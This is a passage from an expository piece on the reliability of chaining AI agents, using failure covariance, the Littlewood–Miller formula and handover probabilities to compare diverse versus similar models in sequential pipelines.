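Using different agents for different steps has no such benefit. If one model reads a contract and another drafts a reply based on its notes, the second model's skill at reading contracts can't rescue a bad set of notes. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂,

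P(both steps succeed) = p₁p₂ + Cov,

where Cov is the covariance between success at the first step and success at the second. The chain does better when this covariance is high, which means that the two steps fail on the same inputs.

Suppose each of two steps fails on 10% of contracts. If both fail on the same contracts, 90% of contracts get through. If the failures are independent, 81% do, and if the steps never fail on the same contract, 80% do. Littlewood and Miller's formula for two versions of a program contains the same covariance, but a low value is desirable there because the system needs only one version to work. Agents with different weaknesses therefore make good backups for each other, but chaining them causes more contracts to fail than chaining agents with the same weaknesses.

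Using different models for different steps can still make sense if each is the best available for its step. The chain improves because the individual steps become more reliable. A reviewing model from another company can also help if it catches mistakes in the previous step and has them corrected, but it is then acting as a backup for that step.

Dividing a chain among agents also adds handovers, which can fail like any other step. If three agents split the ten steps and each of the two handovers succeeds 95% of the time, the chain's success rate falls from 59.9% to 54.0%. Agents can pursue separate lines of research at the same time, and the time saved can make up for such losses. In a strict sequence, each agent has to wait for the one before it, so dividing the work adds the risk of failed handovers without saving any time.
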